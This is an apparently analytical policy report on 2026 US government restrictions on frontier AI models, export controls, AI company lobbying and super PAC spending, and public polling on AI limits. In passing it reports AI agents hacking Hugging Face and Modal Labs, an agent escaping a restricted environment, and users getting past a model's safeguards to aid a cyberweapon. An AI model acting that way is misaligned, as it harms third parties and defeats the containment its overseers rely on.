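Ten days after Trump signed the order, the administration imposed a licence requirement anyway. On 12 June, the Commerce Department directed Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The directive covered foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone within hours.

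The government and Anthropic disagreed about the danger. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports the government's account as told by David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead official on AI. Sacks said that a trusted partner, reportedly Amazon, had shown that users could get round Fable's safeguards to help make a cyberweapon work, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) described a narrow technique that had uncovered a few minor, already known software flaws, which other public models could also find. The company warned that applying the same standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments".

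The controls were brief. On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5 again after intense daily talks, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time". The department ended the controls on 30 June. Fortune (2026) quotes Lutnick explaining that officials had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests, but the quote does not specify what changed in the model.

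OpenAI faced similar pressure without a directive. Officials asked it to hold back GPT-5.6, and on 26 June it released the model only to government-approved partners. By mid-July, the administration was deciding which companies could use new models from both developers, according to *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026).

| What officials limited in 2026 | Method | Authority | Duration |
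|---|---|---|---|
| Wider access to the first Mythos model | Request | No formal authority | Not public |
| Fable 5 | Licence required for foreign users | Export-control law, apparently | 12–30 June |
| Mythos 5 | The same, with exemptions from 26 June | Export-control law, apparently | 12–30 June |
| GPT-5.6 | Request to delay; approved partners first | No formal authority | Limited release began 26 June |
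| Several unreleased models | Rejected or pulled back | Not public | Not public |

The last row comes from *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026), which compares the NSA's part in these decisions to "a secret regulatory regime".

These restrictions needed no appropriation, but they caused other problems. When Mythos 5 went offline, allied governments lost a tool they had been using for their own cybersecurity. OpenAI called the reviews of its model unsustainable. The restrictions also relied on expertise that Congress had already paid for. VandeHei thinks only the NSA, whose headquarters houses tens of thousands of workers, has the staff and skill to test the leading models. A government without such an agency would find this kind of restriction much harder to impose.

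The voluntary review was no more open than the requests. In August, the White House announced that it had finished the framework, but it would not disclose what the framework contained or who had seen it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). The framework was still unpublished in September (CBS News, 2026, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). In October, Conner (2026) called it a de facto licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*.

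Developers can in theory refuse to take part. The Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, thinks they could also release a model despite the government's objections, but expects them to fear legal and financial retaliation if they did. The Fable directive makes that fear reasonable. Leicht argues that no sensible developer will now release a frontier model without asking the government first.

### Can a president require vetting before release?

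Ball, who worked on the AI Action Plan in the White House, and Frazier argue that no existing law clearly lets a president make companies submit models for testing. They look most closely at the Defense Production Act, which lets the government fund the production of critical goods, gather information from industry (usually to find weak points in supply chains), and make companies accept and prioritise defence contracts. Compulsory testing of a commercial model doesn't fit neatly into any of these powers. Biden's order used the act, but only to make companies report information, which is a smaller demand than handing over the model itself.

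The Institute for Law & AI, a research group, was more hopeful. Its memo *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* lists the Defense Production Act and the export regulations among the most promising powers for tracking or licensing frontier models. But it also concludes that a robust system would almost certainly need new legislation, so the disagreement is mainly about how much a president could do before then.

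The Fable directive instead treated letting a foreigner use a model as exporting it. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the Commerce Department can send a company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement immediately and without public consultation. Just Security notes that the department had regularly used such letters to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular Chinese buyers, but never to cut off so many people at once.

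Rozenshtein considers three things that the department might claim to control:

- **The weights.** These are the clearest case, because they are themselves a piece of technology. But ordinary customers never receive them, so the control would mainly affect Anthropic's foreign staff, including some of the people needed to fix the problem.
- **Dangerous answers.** The rules cover information needed to develop or use controlled items, which might include instructions for a cyberattack. To justify banning all foreign use on this basis, the government would have to show that the company's filters do not work.
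- **Any use of the model.** Export law has not traditionally covered foreigners who use American software over the internet. The House passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026 to extend it to them, which suggests that members doubted the existing law was enough.

Rozenshtein concludes that the directive had a plausible legal basis but that the facts were unclear. Anthropic complied and the controls ended after 18 days, which left little time for a court to test them. The June order did not settle the matter either, because its clause on licensing limits only what that section authorises and leaves the government's powers under other laws intact.

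Commentators agree more about what should replace this improvised system. *Governing AI R&D* (2025) argues that authority to restrict releases must come from Congress, and that an approval system may have to give companies a fair procedure before the government denies approval. Rozenshtein also wants Congress to set standards. Even Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, provided the process is set out in law and based on technical facts.

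The James Madison Institute opposes the power itself, because it expects future administrations to use any such checkpoint for political ends. Recent events partly support that objection. In February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic (Rozenshtein, 2026, *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*). The company had refused to let the armed forces use its models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance, so in that case the government was trying to remove a limit on AI. Hegseth later publicly celebrated the Fable directive. But officials also held back OpenAI's model, so a vendetta against Anthropic cannot be the whole explanation.

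### Restrictions aimed abroad

The longest-lasting American restrictions on AI development apply to China. In October 2022 the Biden administration barred sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and much of the equipment for making them, and it later tightened the rules several times. Export controls are prevention measures because a developer without enough chips cannot train the largest models.

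Chip export controls won support that domestic limits did not, largely because they are meant to protect the US lead over China, which Speaker Johnson and other opponents of domestic limits fear losing. The controls also place almost no burden on American AI developers and may even leave more chips for them to buy. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan, who oppose most restrictions on AI, call chip controls "a modest intervention" because countries routinely restrict exports of sensitive goods. But they doubt that the controls do much to keep dangerous capabilities from spreading.

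Chip controls hurt a powerful company, Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, and the Trump administration loosened them. In April 2025 it required a licence to export the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. It reversed course that summer, and Nvidia agreed to give the government 15 percent of the revenue from those sales. In December 2025 Trump said he would allow sales of the much stronger H200 to approved Chinese customers in return for 25 percent of the revenue.

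Congress often wanted stricter controls than the president did. The Senate's version of the defence bill for fiscal 2026 included the GAIN AI Act, which would have made chip companies serve American buyers before Chinese ones. Nvidia and the White House opposed it, and the final law left it out. In January 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a bill that would let Congress review and block chip sales, as it can with arms sales.

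Prediction 1 explains this loosening better than prediction 2 does. Competition with China made the controls popular, but Nvidia, which had billions of dollars at stake, still got exceptions. It had to persuade only the administration, because the executive branch decides on licences.

### One set of discoveries, two responses

The government responded to one threat, AI discoveries in cryptography, with both a resilience measure and a prevention measure, which allows an unusually close comparison of the two. VandeHei reports that from the summer of 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and CAISI that their models were making unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption. The companies had not broken the encryption in common use, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power.

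The administration asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research. Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, relays a *New York Times* report that the NSA also wanted any further research limited to a small team that would coordinate with the agency. One fear among intelligence officials was that China could steal the results.

On 2 December, the NSA publicly urged the owners of national-security systems, such as military and intelligence networks, to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, encryption designed to withstand attacks by quantum computers. It warned that some equipment bought today may be impossible to secure later (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems*).

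This call built on a June order in which Trump told agencies to move their most important systems to quantum-resistant key exchange by the end of 2030 and to new digital signatures by the end of 2031. Ars Technica's *White House drastically shortens deadline for dropping quantum-vulnerable crypto* (2026) notes that this was about five years sooner than the previous deadline for many organisations. Contractors also have until the end of 2030, but the law firm Jenner & Block found no direct mandate for companies that run critical infrastructure. The Treasury set up a voluntary task force for banks in August.

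| | Faster switch to new encryption | Pause on research |
|---|---|---|
| Kind | Resilience | Prevention |
| Time to take effect | Years; main deadlines in 2030 and 2031 | As soon as a company agrees |
| Who has to act | Agencies, contractors, equipment makers | Two or three AI companies |
| Public cost | Billions of dollars | Little beyond NSA staff time |
| Compliance so far | Too early to measure | Unclear |

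In 2024 the White House estimated that moving federal civilian systems to post-quantum cryptography would cost about $7.1 billion by 2035, excluding national-security systems. Trump's order, *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks*, directs officials to look for savings such as shared purchasing. The work is slow partly because organisations often don't know which encryption they use. The R Street Institute's *What Does the NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Memo Mean?* (2026) notes that the first of the six steps in the NSA's advice is an inventory.

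The pause would be far quicker and cheaper, but there is little evidence that everyone observed it. VandeHei could not establish whether all the companies had agreed. Anthropic published new cryptography papers on 30 November, although that research was separate from the discoveries that alarmed officials and may predate the request. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement that they had restricted access to their findings, but they did not announce a pause. They also promised to finish their own switch to the new encryption in the first half of 2027, more than three years before the federal deadline.

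Even if the companies paused for a year and agencies met the 2030 deadline, some important systems would still use the old encryption for three years after the research resumed. Other researchers could reach the same results sooner, as the joint statement suggests, since the two companies made their discoveries independently. The pause is best seen as a way to allow more time for the switch to new encryption, and it is worth much less if the switch runs late.

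### Trump's public position

Publicly, Trump has consistently opposed new restrictions on AI companies. In a September post quoted by Roll Call, he wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". By then, his administration had forced two frontier models off the market for more than two weeks, held back a third and finished a secret review framework. He has since put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a "Super Intelligence Task Force". VandeHei thinks Clayton got the job partly because he oversees the NSA.

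The post can be reconciled with the practice because Trump objects to rules written by Congress or the states, which would bind him as well as the companies. Case-by-case control leaves the decision with the president, who can restrict a model one week and release it the next without defending a general standard. It also makes the restrictions hard to count. The NSA may have enforced several that nobody formally introduced, advanced or enacted, so a tally of laws and published orders will understate how much prevention the United States has.

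Representative Lori Trahan wants Congress to give responsibility for AI safety to the Commerce Department, "out in the open where the public can see it". Some officials might welcome this, since Leicht reports that not all of them want to be responsible for every new AI risk, and that the White House has been pursuing a self-regulatory organisation that could take over part of the work.

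## Which measures did AI companies support and oppose?

In 2024 and 2025, most of the large AI companies opposed state limits on releasing models, and several wanted Congress to override state AI laws. In 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI began asking for limits on the whole industry, including their own companies. The companies have supported resilience more consistently, though mainly by offering products they also sell. The hospitals and utilities that would do much of the hardening welcome help but tend to oppose mandates.

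### Positions on the main bills

| Proposal | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google and Meta | Andreessen Horowitz (investor) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, 2024 | Asked for changes, then said the benefits probably outweighed the costs | Opposed | Objected | Opposed |
| Ten-year freeze on state AI laws, 2025 | Opposed | Had asked the White House for federal preemption | Favoured preemption | Favoured preemption |
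| SB 53, 2025 | Endorsed | Asked California to accept compliance with federal or European rules instead | Meta called it a positive step once it was law | Criticised it |

The companies' resistance weakened as the bills required less of them. SB 1047 could have kept a model off the market, while SB 53 mostly makes developers publish documents that the largest ones were already writing. OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed New York's RAISE Act when Governor Hochul signed it on the condition that the legislature weaken it.

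OpenAI and Anthropic disagreed more sharply about liability. In April 2026, OpenAI supported an Illinois bill that would have shielded developers from lawsuits over catastrophes caused by their models if they had published safety reports and had not acted intentionally or recklessly. Anthropic opposed it. Under such a law, victims, their insurers and taxpayers would pay more of the cost of a disaster.

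The companies split differently over open-weight models. In July 2026, when a ban looked possible, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, shared an open letter defending them. Fortune (2026) lists Meta, Microsoft and Perplexity among the signatories, with OpenAI on a later, longer list. Huang argued that open models, which create demand for Nvidia's chips, improve safety and cybersecurity.

Anthropic, which does not publish its models' weights, replied that it had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models" (Willison, 2026). It did want a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, in which a company trains a model on the outputs of a rival's model. A crackdown would restrict Anthropic's competitors, so Anthropic would benefit commercially whether or not it improved safety.

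### Campaign money

Two networks of super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections, fought over AI policy in 2026. Leading the Future wants light regulation and national rules that override state laws, while its rival, Public First, wants stronger safeguards. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats.

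The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave Leading the Future $25 million each. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, were also among its biggest donors. Amodei gave Public First $1 million. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic itself gave millions to a nonprofit associated with Public First, on condition that the money not go to elections. Such a gift can still pay for lobbying and issue advertising.

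The most expensive contest was the June Democratic primary in New York's 12th District, where Alex Bores, a co-author of the RAISE Act, was running for Congress. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million opposing him, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Sledge counts $21.3 million from the two networks together, about 42 percent of their total primary spending.

Bores, the legislator Leading the Future wanted to punish, finished second to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety and did not oppose regulation. Public First outspent Leading the Future by nearly two to one, but its candidate still lost. Bores said afterwards that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI", according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026).

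Leading the Future became more cautious after that. By Sledge's count, only 5 percent of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by late October. The most Leading the Future spent on a competitive race was $4.8 million to support Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. She lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline". Most Republicans backed by either network also lost.

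Win rates are a poor guide to what such money achieves. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, found that Fairshake, the cryptocurrency super PAC that Leading the Future modelled itself on, won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. Tomorrow Together, a committee that backs limits on AI and data centres, won all six of its races, but Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #85*, think it is unclear how much AI affected the congressional results. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, doubts that AI decided many votes outside local races and ballot measures.

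The money may have mattered more before the election, if legislators avoided AI bills for fear of being targeted like Bores. That effect would not show up in the election results. But a fund that keeps losing competitive races should frighten fewer people, and Leading the Future ended the cycle with just over $20 million, down from around $100 million. Even Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

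Both networks' stated aims concern rules for AI developers. This fits prediction 1, because a developer has far more at stake in a licensing law than in a pathogen detector.

### Hardening as a product and a gift

In April 2026, Anthropic launched Project Glasswing instead of releasing its Mythos model publicly. The company gave access to Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, the Linux Foundation and other partners, plus about 40 more organisations that build or maintain critical software. They could use the model to find flaws in their own code before attackers had a similar one.

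Anthropic promised up to $100 million in credits for using Mythos and $4 million in donations to groups that secure open-source software. The credits would cost Anthropic less than giving away $100 million in cash. If serving the model cost half of what Anthropic charges, for example, $100 million in credits would cost the company $50 million. Once the credits ran out, partners would pay $25 for each million tokens (pieces of words) they sent to Mythos and $125 for each million it produced, five times the price of Anthropic's best public model at the time.

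When Anthropic announced the project, Mythos had found thousands of serious flaws, including a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Maintainers had fixed fewer than 1 percent of them. Many open-source maintainers are volunteers, and each flaw found gives them another repair to make, so the $4 million matters more to them than the credits do.

OpenAI's Daybreak, launched the following month, combines the company's models with an agent that searches a customer's code for flaws, tests whether they are real and proposes fixes. OpenAI reserves its least restricted cyber models for defenders it has vetted.

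Both programmes combine resilience with prevention. Patching is a resilience measure, but participants get a head start on it only because the company withholds the model from everyone else. This selective access also means the company decides who counts as critical, and a multinational bank is easier to enrol than a rural water district with no security staff.

In October 2025 the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, committed $25 billion to curing diseases and to AI resilience, without a firm timetable. In March 2026 it said it would spend at least $1 billion over the next year on all its programmes, including resilience. If a tenth of that went to resilience, it would exceed the $84 million a year that the Institute for Progress wants for CAISI. The commitment is large by government standards, but the foundation can change its priorities without a vote, and much of its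 wealth is its stake in OpenAI.

Companies probably favour hardening partly because it sells their products. Every hospital that buys an AI system to defend itself against AI-assisted attacks is a new customer, and hardening leaves the developer free to keep improving its models. It also shifts costs to the hospital, which pays for the repairs and any downtime even when a developer increased the danger by releasing a model.

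The companies give a different reason. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) argues that AI systems are likely to be among the best tools for defending against AI that others build carelessly or use maliciously. Mythos makes this plausible, since it found the old flaw in OpenBSD using the same ability that made it dangerous.

AI companies' self-interest helps predict which defences they will offer, though it is no reason to reject a useful one. They will readily supply tools to customers who can pay. They have less reason to fund vaccine factories or respirator stockpiles, and still less to accept a levy for them. Simons and colleagues found the same pattern at Microsoft.

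### The turn towards limits

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, during which its agents also hacked at least one other company, Modal Labs. A week later, AI employees published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement warning that AI might soon speed up its own development beyond anyone's control. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that the signatories included senior executives. Amodei, Jakub Pachocki (OpenAI's chief scientist) and Jared Kaplan (a co-founder of Anthropic) all signed, and the total later passed 1,300.

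The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools" that a slowdown would need, but did not ask for a slowdown itself. These tools barely exist. Fist and colleagues cite an estimate that barely 50 people worldwide, even on an optimistic count, work on verifying how others use their AI chips. A company could sign the letter without giving up anything, although the signatures made it harder for executives to dismiss the idea later.

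In an interview quoted in Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Altman said that companies might have to slow down "to give ourselves enough time for society to harden". On this view, pacing and resilience measures are complements, as with the pause in cryptography research that the NSA requested.

By the autumn both companies were proposing restrictions. Amodei's first *We Must Pace the Frontier* essay suggested placing outside evaluators inside companies, having democratic governments and industry govern the pace of AI together, and coordinating with China while keeping export controls. The sequel, published on 30 November, outlined legislation with five elements:

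- risk assessments;
- testing and audits;
- embedded evaluators with access like an employee's;
- speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement;
- pacing of the frontier as a whole.

The first three are oversight and the last two are prevention.

Amodei still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", though in the post quoted by Newsweek he was open to a verifiable global pause. These positions conflict less than they appear to, because one of his objections to a pause is that authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, and a pause that verifiably bound China would remove that objection. His other objections, that AI has great benefits and that careful companies can build it safely, would remain.

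Anthropic also took some steps alone. It postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said the company needed time to improve its security and the model's alignment (Landymore, 2026, *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*). Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help develop later ones. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that more than 100 staff moved to safety work.

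Six weeks is a real sacrifice in a market this competitive, but it is short compared with the years a utility may need to replace old equipment. The 14-day wait is mild, because a company that finished a new frontier model every three months could still use each one to develop its successors about 85 percent of the time.

Altman and Brockman published their own proposal on the same day. They wrote that AI companies should agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed human ability, and that a developer should have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI had paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped from another restricted environment. The company said the pause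 came "at a real competitive cost" and wants common rules so that cautious developers do not fall behind.

The proposal does not set the first limit, name anyone to check compliance or provide a penalty. It suggests basing the limit on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, where lower scores are better. A model that always gives the correct next word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, and one that always gives it a probability of one in five has a perplexity of 5. A developer would need approval to take a model below an agreed score, but the proposal does not specify who would give it.

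Kaplan replied on 4 December in Anthropic's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's scores and offered to collaborate, but objected that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and that developers could easily game it. He also expected a limit to push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks. Such training can make a model much better at hacking without improving its text prediction, so a developer could stay within the limit while its model became more dangerous.

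This dispute is about design rather than principle, a large change from the arguments over SB 1047. The most obvious causes are the incidents of July and September and pressure from staff. Commercial motives may also have contributed. The administration was already holding back models case by case, and a published limit would at least be predictable. The leading companies may also gain from a rule that stops their rivals from overtaking them.

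Brockman's conduct shows why critics are suspicious. He helped fund Leading the Future and gave $26 million to MAGA Inc., a super PAC that supports Trump, while Trump was opposing new restrictions on AI companies. He then co-wrote a blog post proposing limits on superintelligence. He might prefer one national or international rule to fifty state laws, or he might have changed his mind after two serious incidents, which would be reasonable. Support for a specific federal bill that set a limit and named an enforcer would be better evidence of his position than the donations or the blog post.

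### Collusion, capture or both

Even companies that sincerely support a slowdown face a legal problem, because American antitrust law forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict output. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*).

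Similar public statements do not by themselves prove an agreement, so the suit may be hard to win. A signed pact to hold models below an agreed perplexity would be much easier to challenge, unless a statute authorised it. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver covering safety talks, while Altman said safety work need not wait for one. The US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) found that most of the antitrust experts who answered its question opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. The failed Schiff–Banks amendment would have given companies firmer protection.

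After Amodei promised to campaign for strong state and federal guardrails, Representative Thomas Massie replied by accusing technology executives of writing their own rules, an arrangement he called a "doom loop". Trump, by contrast, asked in a post that Solender cites when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them.

The record partly supports Massie. Industry pressure helped make New York's bill similar to California's law, and fixed compliance costs favour large companies. If audits and embedded evaluators cost $10 million a year, a developer with $10 billion in revenue would spend 0.1 percent of it on them, while one with $100 million would spend 10 percent. Exempting small developers solves this problem, but the exemption no longer works if one of them builds a dangerous model.

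But companies have also failed to get much of what they wanted. The Senate rejected the ten-year freeze on state laws almost unanimously, and Leading the Future lost its most expensive competitive race of the general election. The companies also want different laws, as their split over SB 53 and the Illinois bill showed. Some developers now ask for evaluators inside their own offices, which Massie's "doom loop" does not explain, although the danger it describes is real.

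### The companies that would do the hardening

Even with a free AI tool, resilience costs hospitals, utilities and software makers money. If the tool finds 200 flaws in a small water utility's equipment, someone still has to do almost all the work of deciding which are urgent, getting fixes from the manufacturer and installing them without interrupting the water supply.

The American Hospital Association has supported voluntary security goals and federal help but opposed mandatory requirements backed by penalties, arguing that these would punish hospitals for being victims of crime. The Biden administration's 2024 proposal for stronger protection of health records would have cost hospitals, insurers and others an estimated $9 billion in its first year.

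Like AI companies, water utilities have preferred rules that they help to write. In 2023 the Environmental Protection Agency told states to include cybersecurity in their inspections of water systems. Three states sued, the American Water Works Association and the National Rural Water Association joined them, and the agency withdrew the instruction that October. The American Water Works Association wanted an organisation led by utilities to write the standards instead, under federal supervision.

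Software makers are in a better position, because many received early access to Mythos and can fix a flaw once for millions of customers. Dozens of them, including Microsoft and Google, signed a voluntary federal pledge in 2024 to make their products more secure. The pledge created no legal liability, and most software contracts still leave customers to bear the losses from a flaw. Making software makers pay for those losses would give them a stronger reason to find flaws before attackers do, but also to lobby against liability.

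Companies can also welcome a mandate that binds their competitors, as many DNA suppliers have done with screening. Protection from lawsuits can win their support too. Business groups have supported renewing the 2015 information-sharing law, which encourages companies to share useful information by shielding those that take part from liability, and does not require them to fix anything.

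## What do voters say they want, and what do they reward?

Most Americans want AI companies to meet safety standards, even if this slows the technology down. Far fewer count AI among the issues they care about most, and there is little evidence that it decided many votes in the 2026 midterms. On resilience, Americans tell researchers they want the government to prepare for disasters, but the best-known study of actual elections found that they do not reward presidents for doing so.

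### Support for limits

*The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026) reports interviews with 1,202 adults between 24 and 27 September 2026, just over two weeks after Jacob Coxon's warning. Of those interviewed, 91 percent said it was very or somewhat important for the country to establish guardrails for AI, and 74 percent had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. "Guardrails" could mean anything from a published safety plan to a ban, so the first figure is little guide to which measures people want. On the narrower question of requiring AI companies to "meet independent safety standards, even if it slows down AI development", 86 percent were in favour and 9 percent against. Neither California's SB 53 nor New York's RAISE Act sets such a standard.

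Most Democrats and a smaller majority of Republicans think AI is developing too fast. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a survey of 2,140 adults by AP-NORC, a polling centre, from 24 to 28 September. Overall, 64 percent of respondents thought AI was developing too fast, including 76 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans.

Other surveys cover particular measures. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer-advocacy group, cites a Gallup survey on safety rules. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) describes a Fox News poll, and Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) compares the parties' views on strict regulation. Some of the pollsters favour limits themselves, including the Future of Life Institute (2025) and the AI Policy Institute (*The AI Safety Majority*, 2026). The progressive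 news site Common Dreams reported a poll by Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm, on the Sanders–Casar proposal.

| Source | Date and respondents | Proposal | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public Citizen, citing Gallup | September 2025; adults | Rules for AI safety and data security, even if AI develops more slowly | 80% |
| Future of Life Institute | October 2025; adults | An immediate pause until safety is proven | Just under two-thirds |
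| Balara, for Fox News | December 2025; registered voters | Careful development, rather than rapid advance to stay ahead of countries like China | 8 in 10 |
| AI Policy Institute | 10–11 June 2026; 1,007 likely voters | A guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems | 86% |
| Rutgers University | July 2026; 5,154 adults | Strict regulation of AI | 62% of Democrats, 57% of Republicans |
| Common Dreams, on Data for Progress | September 2026; over 1,300 likely voters | A pause until guardrails exist, and a ban on superintelligence | More than two-thirds |

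Support for a pause depends heavily on the alternatives a poll offers. About two-thirds of respondents backed a pause when the Future of Life Institute and Data for Progress presented it as a proposal to accept or reject. When Quinnipiac offered four options for the pace of development, 30 percent chose to "stop developing powerful AI systems until their safety can be evaluated", while 47 percent wanted to slow down. Many people who would accept a pause probably prefer a milder option when one is offered. A legislator could truthfully cite either two-thirds or 30 percent as the level of support.

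The Quinnipiac and Gallup results suggest that mentioning delay deters few people. But the delay in those questions would mainly affect companies that most respondents distrust. Neither question mentions a loss to respondents themselves, such as a later cure for a disease or a smaller pension. The high support fits prediction 6, that people would rather put the burden on whoever creates a risk, but it does not show how they would react to sharing that burden.

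The China argument also persuades fewer voters than its prominence in Congress would suggest. In the Fox News poll, only 2 in 10 chose advancing AI rapidly, even though competition with countries like China was the reason given in the question. Ortutay and Sanders (2026) report in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast, a new AP-NORC poll* that about 8 in 10 adults thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly less than half thought the same about competing with China.

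Still, 69 percent of Quinnipiac's respondents considered it important to stay ahead of China, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026), which notes that it is unclear how they rank this against safety. None of these questions covers the hardest case, in which the United States pauses and China does not.

Most of this support existed before the incidents of summer 2026. The Gallup survey and the off-switch poll came before the Hugging Face attack. In September, 53 percent of Quinnipiac's respondents expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed from March. The attack and Coxon's resignation seem to have changed legislators' sense of urgency more than the public's view of AI.

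### The missing comparison with resilience

These questions are all about AI companies, their products or the pace of development. None tests whether people would pay more tax for pathogen monitoring or safer hospital computers, or whether they would prefer that spending to limits on models. The 86 percent support for safety standards therefore doesn't show that voters prefer restriction to resilience, because resilience measures might be just as popular.

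A survey experiment could make the comparison by asking each respondent about one of three policies, chosen at random and given the same stated cost and benefit: a limit on releasing models, a tax-funded defence programme, or the same programme funded by the levy on AI companies suggested under prediction 6. Comparing the 91 percent support for guardrails with a separate poll on, say, vaccine stockpiles would not work, because the wording and the costs would differ.

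One Quinnipiac result suggests that resilience measures could appeal to voters. More people worried about humans using AI to do harm (52 percent) than about autonomous AI agents doing harm (33 percent). Screening DNA orders and patching software defend directly against misuse, though limits on who can use a model might also help.

But people may not have firm views on such choices. When Rutgers researchers asked people to judge whether 12 statements about AI were accurate, the average score was 48 percent. Daily AI users scored 49 percent, although 82 percent of them said they understood the basics. The polls are probably a better guide to people's broad goals than to their preferences among detailed policies.

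### How much voters care

Someone can support a policy without caring enough to vote on it. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, describes a survey of 3,008 registered voters from 29 May to 3 June 2026. In it, 27 percent thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6 percent of all voters named AI as one of their top two issues. 25 percent of voters expected extinction but left AI out of their top two, so only about 2 percent expected extinction and ranked AI highly. That is roughly one in fourteen of those who expected extinction, which means they were hardly more likely than other voters to make AI a priority.

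Some voters may have thought their vote would make no difference. In the AP-NORC poll, 39 percent trusted neither party to do a good job on AI. Jain's survey preceded the Hugging Face attack and Coxon's resignation, so the share naming AI as a top issue may also have risen by November.

Five weeks before the election, Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026) reported that 71 percent of registered voters preferred candidates who supported stricter AI guardrails. The question isolated AI, but real candidates also have a party and positions on other issues, such as health care. Democrats led Republicans by 42 percent to 29 on handling AI, but this 13-point lead was close to their 12-point lead in the overall House vote, so AI is not needed to explain their advantage. The share with no opinion was 16 percent on AI and at most 6 percent on each of the other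 six issues.

Even the Democrats' lead on AI may be shallow. In the AP-NORC poll, taken the same week, only 23 percent of adults trusted the Democrats more on AI, and 21 percent trusted the Republicans more. The polls probably differ so much because AP-NORC let people answer "neither", while Quinnipiac counted "no difference" only when respondents volunteered it.

After the midterms, Senator Bernie Sanders said AI had become "a major campaign issue all over the country", Newsweek reported. An issue can be prominent in campaigns without changing votes. Claims Journal reported that many candidates from both parties were running against AI expansion. Where both candidates in a race did so, voters could not choose between them on that issue.

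Individual races are hard to interpret for the same reason. Alex Bores lost to another candidate who had campaigned on AI safety, and Annie Andrews won in South Carolina in a year when Democrats did well in much of the country. Hashim's view that AI mattered mostly in local races and ballot measures is plausible, because data centres visibly affect the people who live near them. In September, 72 percent of Quinnipiac's respondents said they would oppose a new data centre in their community, up from 65 percent in March.

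### Rewards for relief but not preparedness

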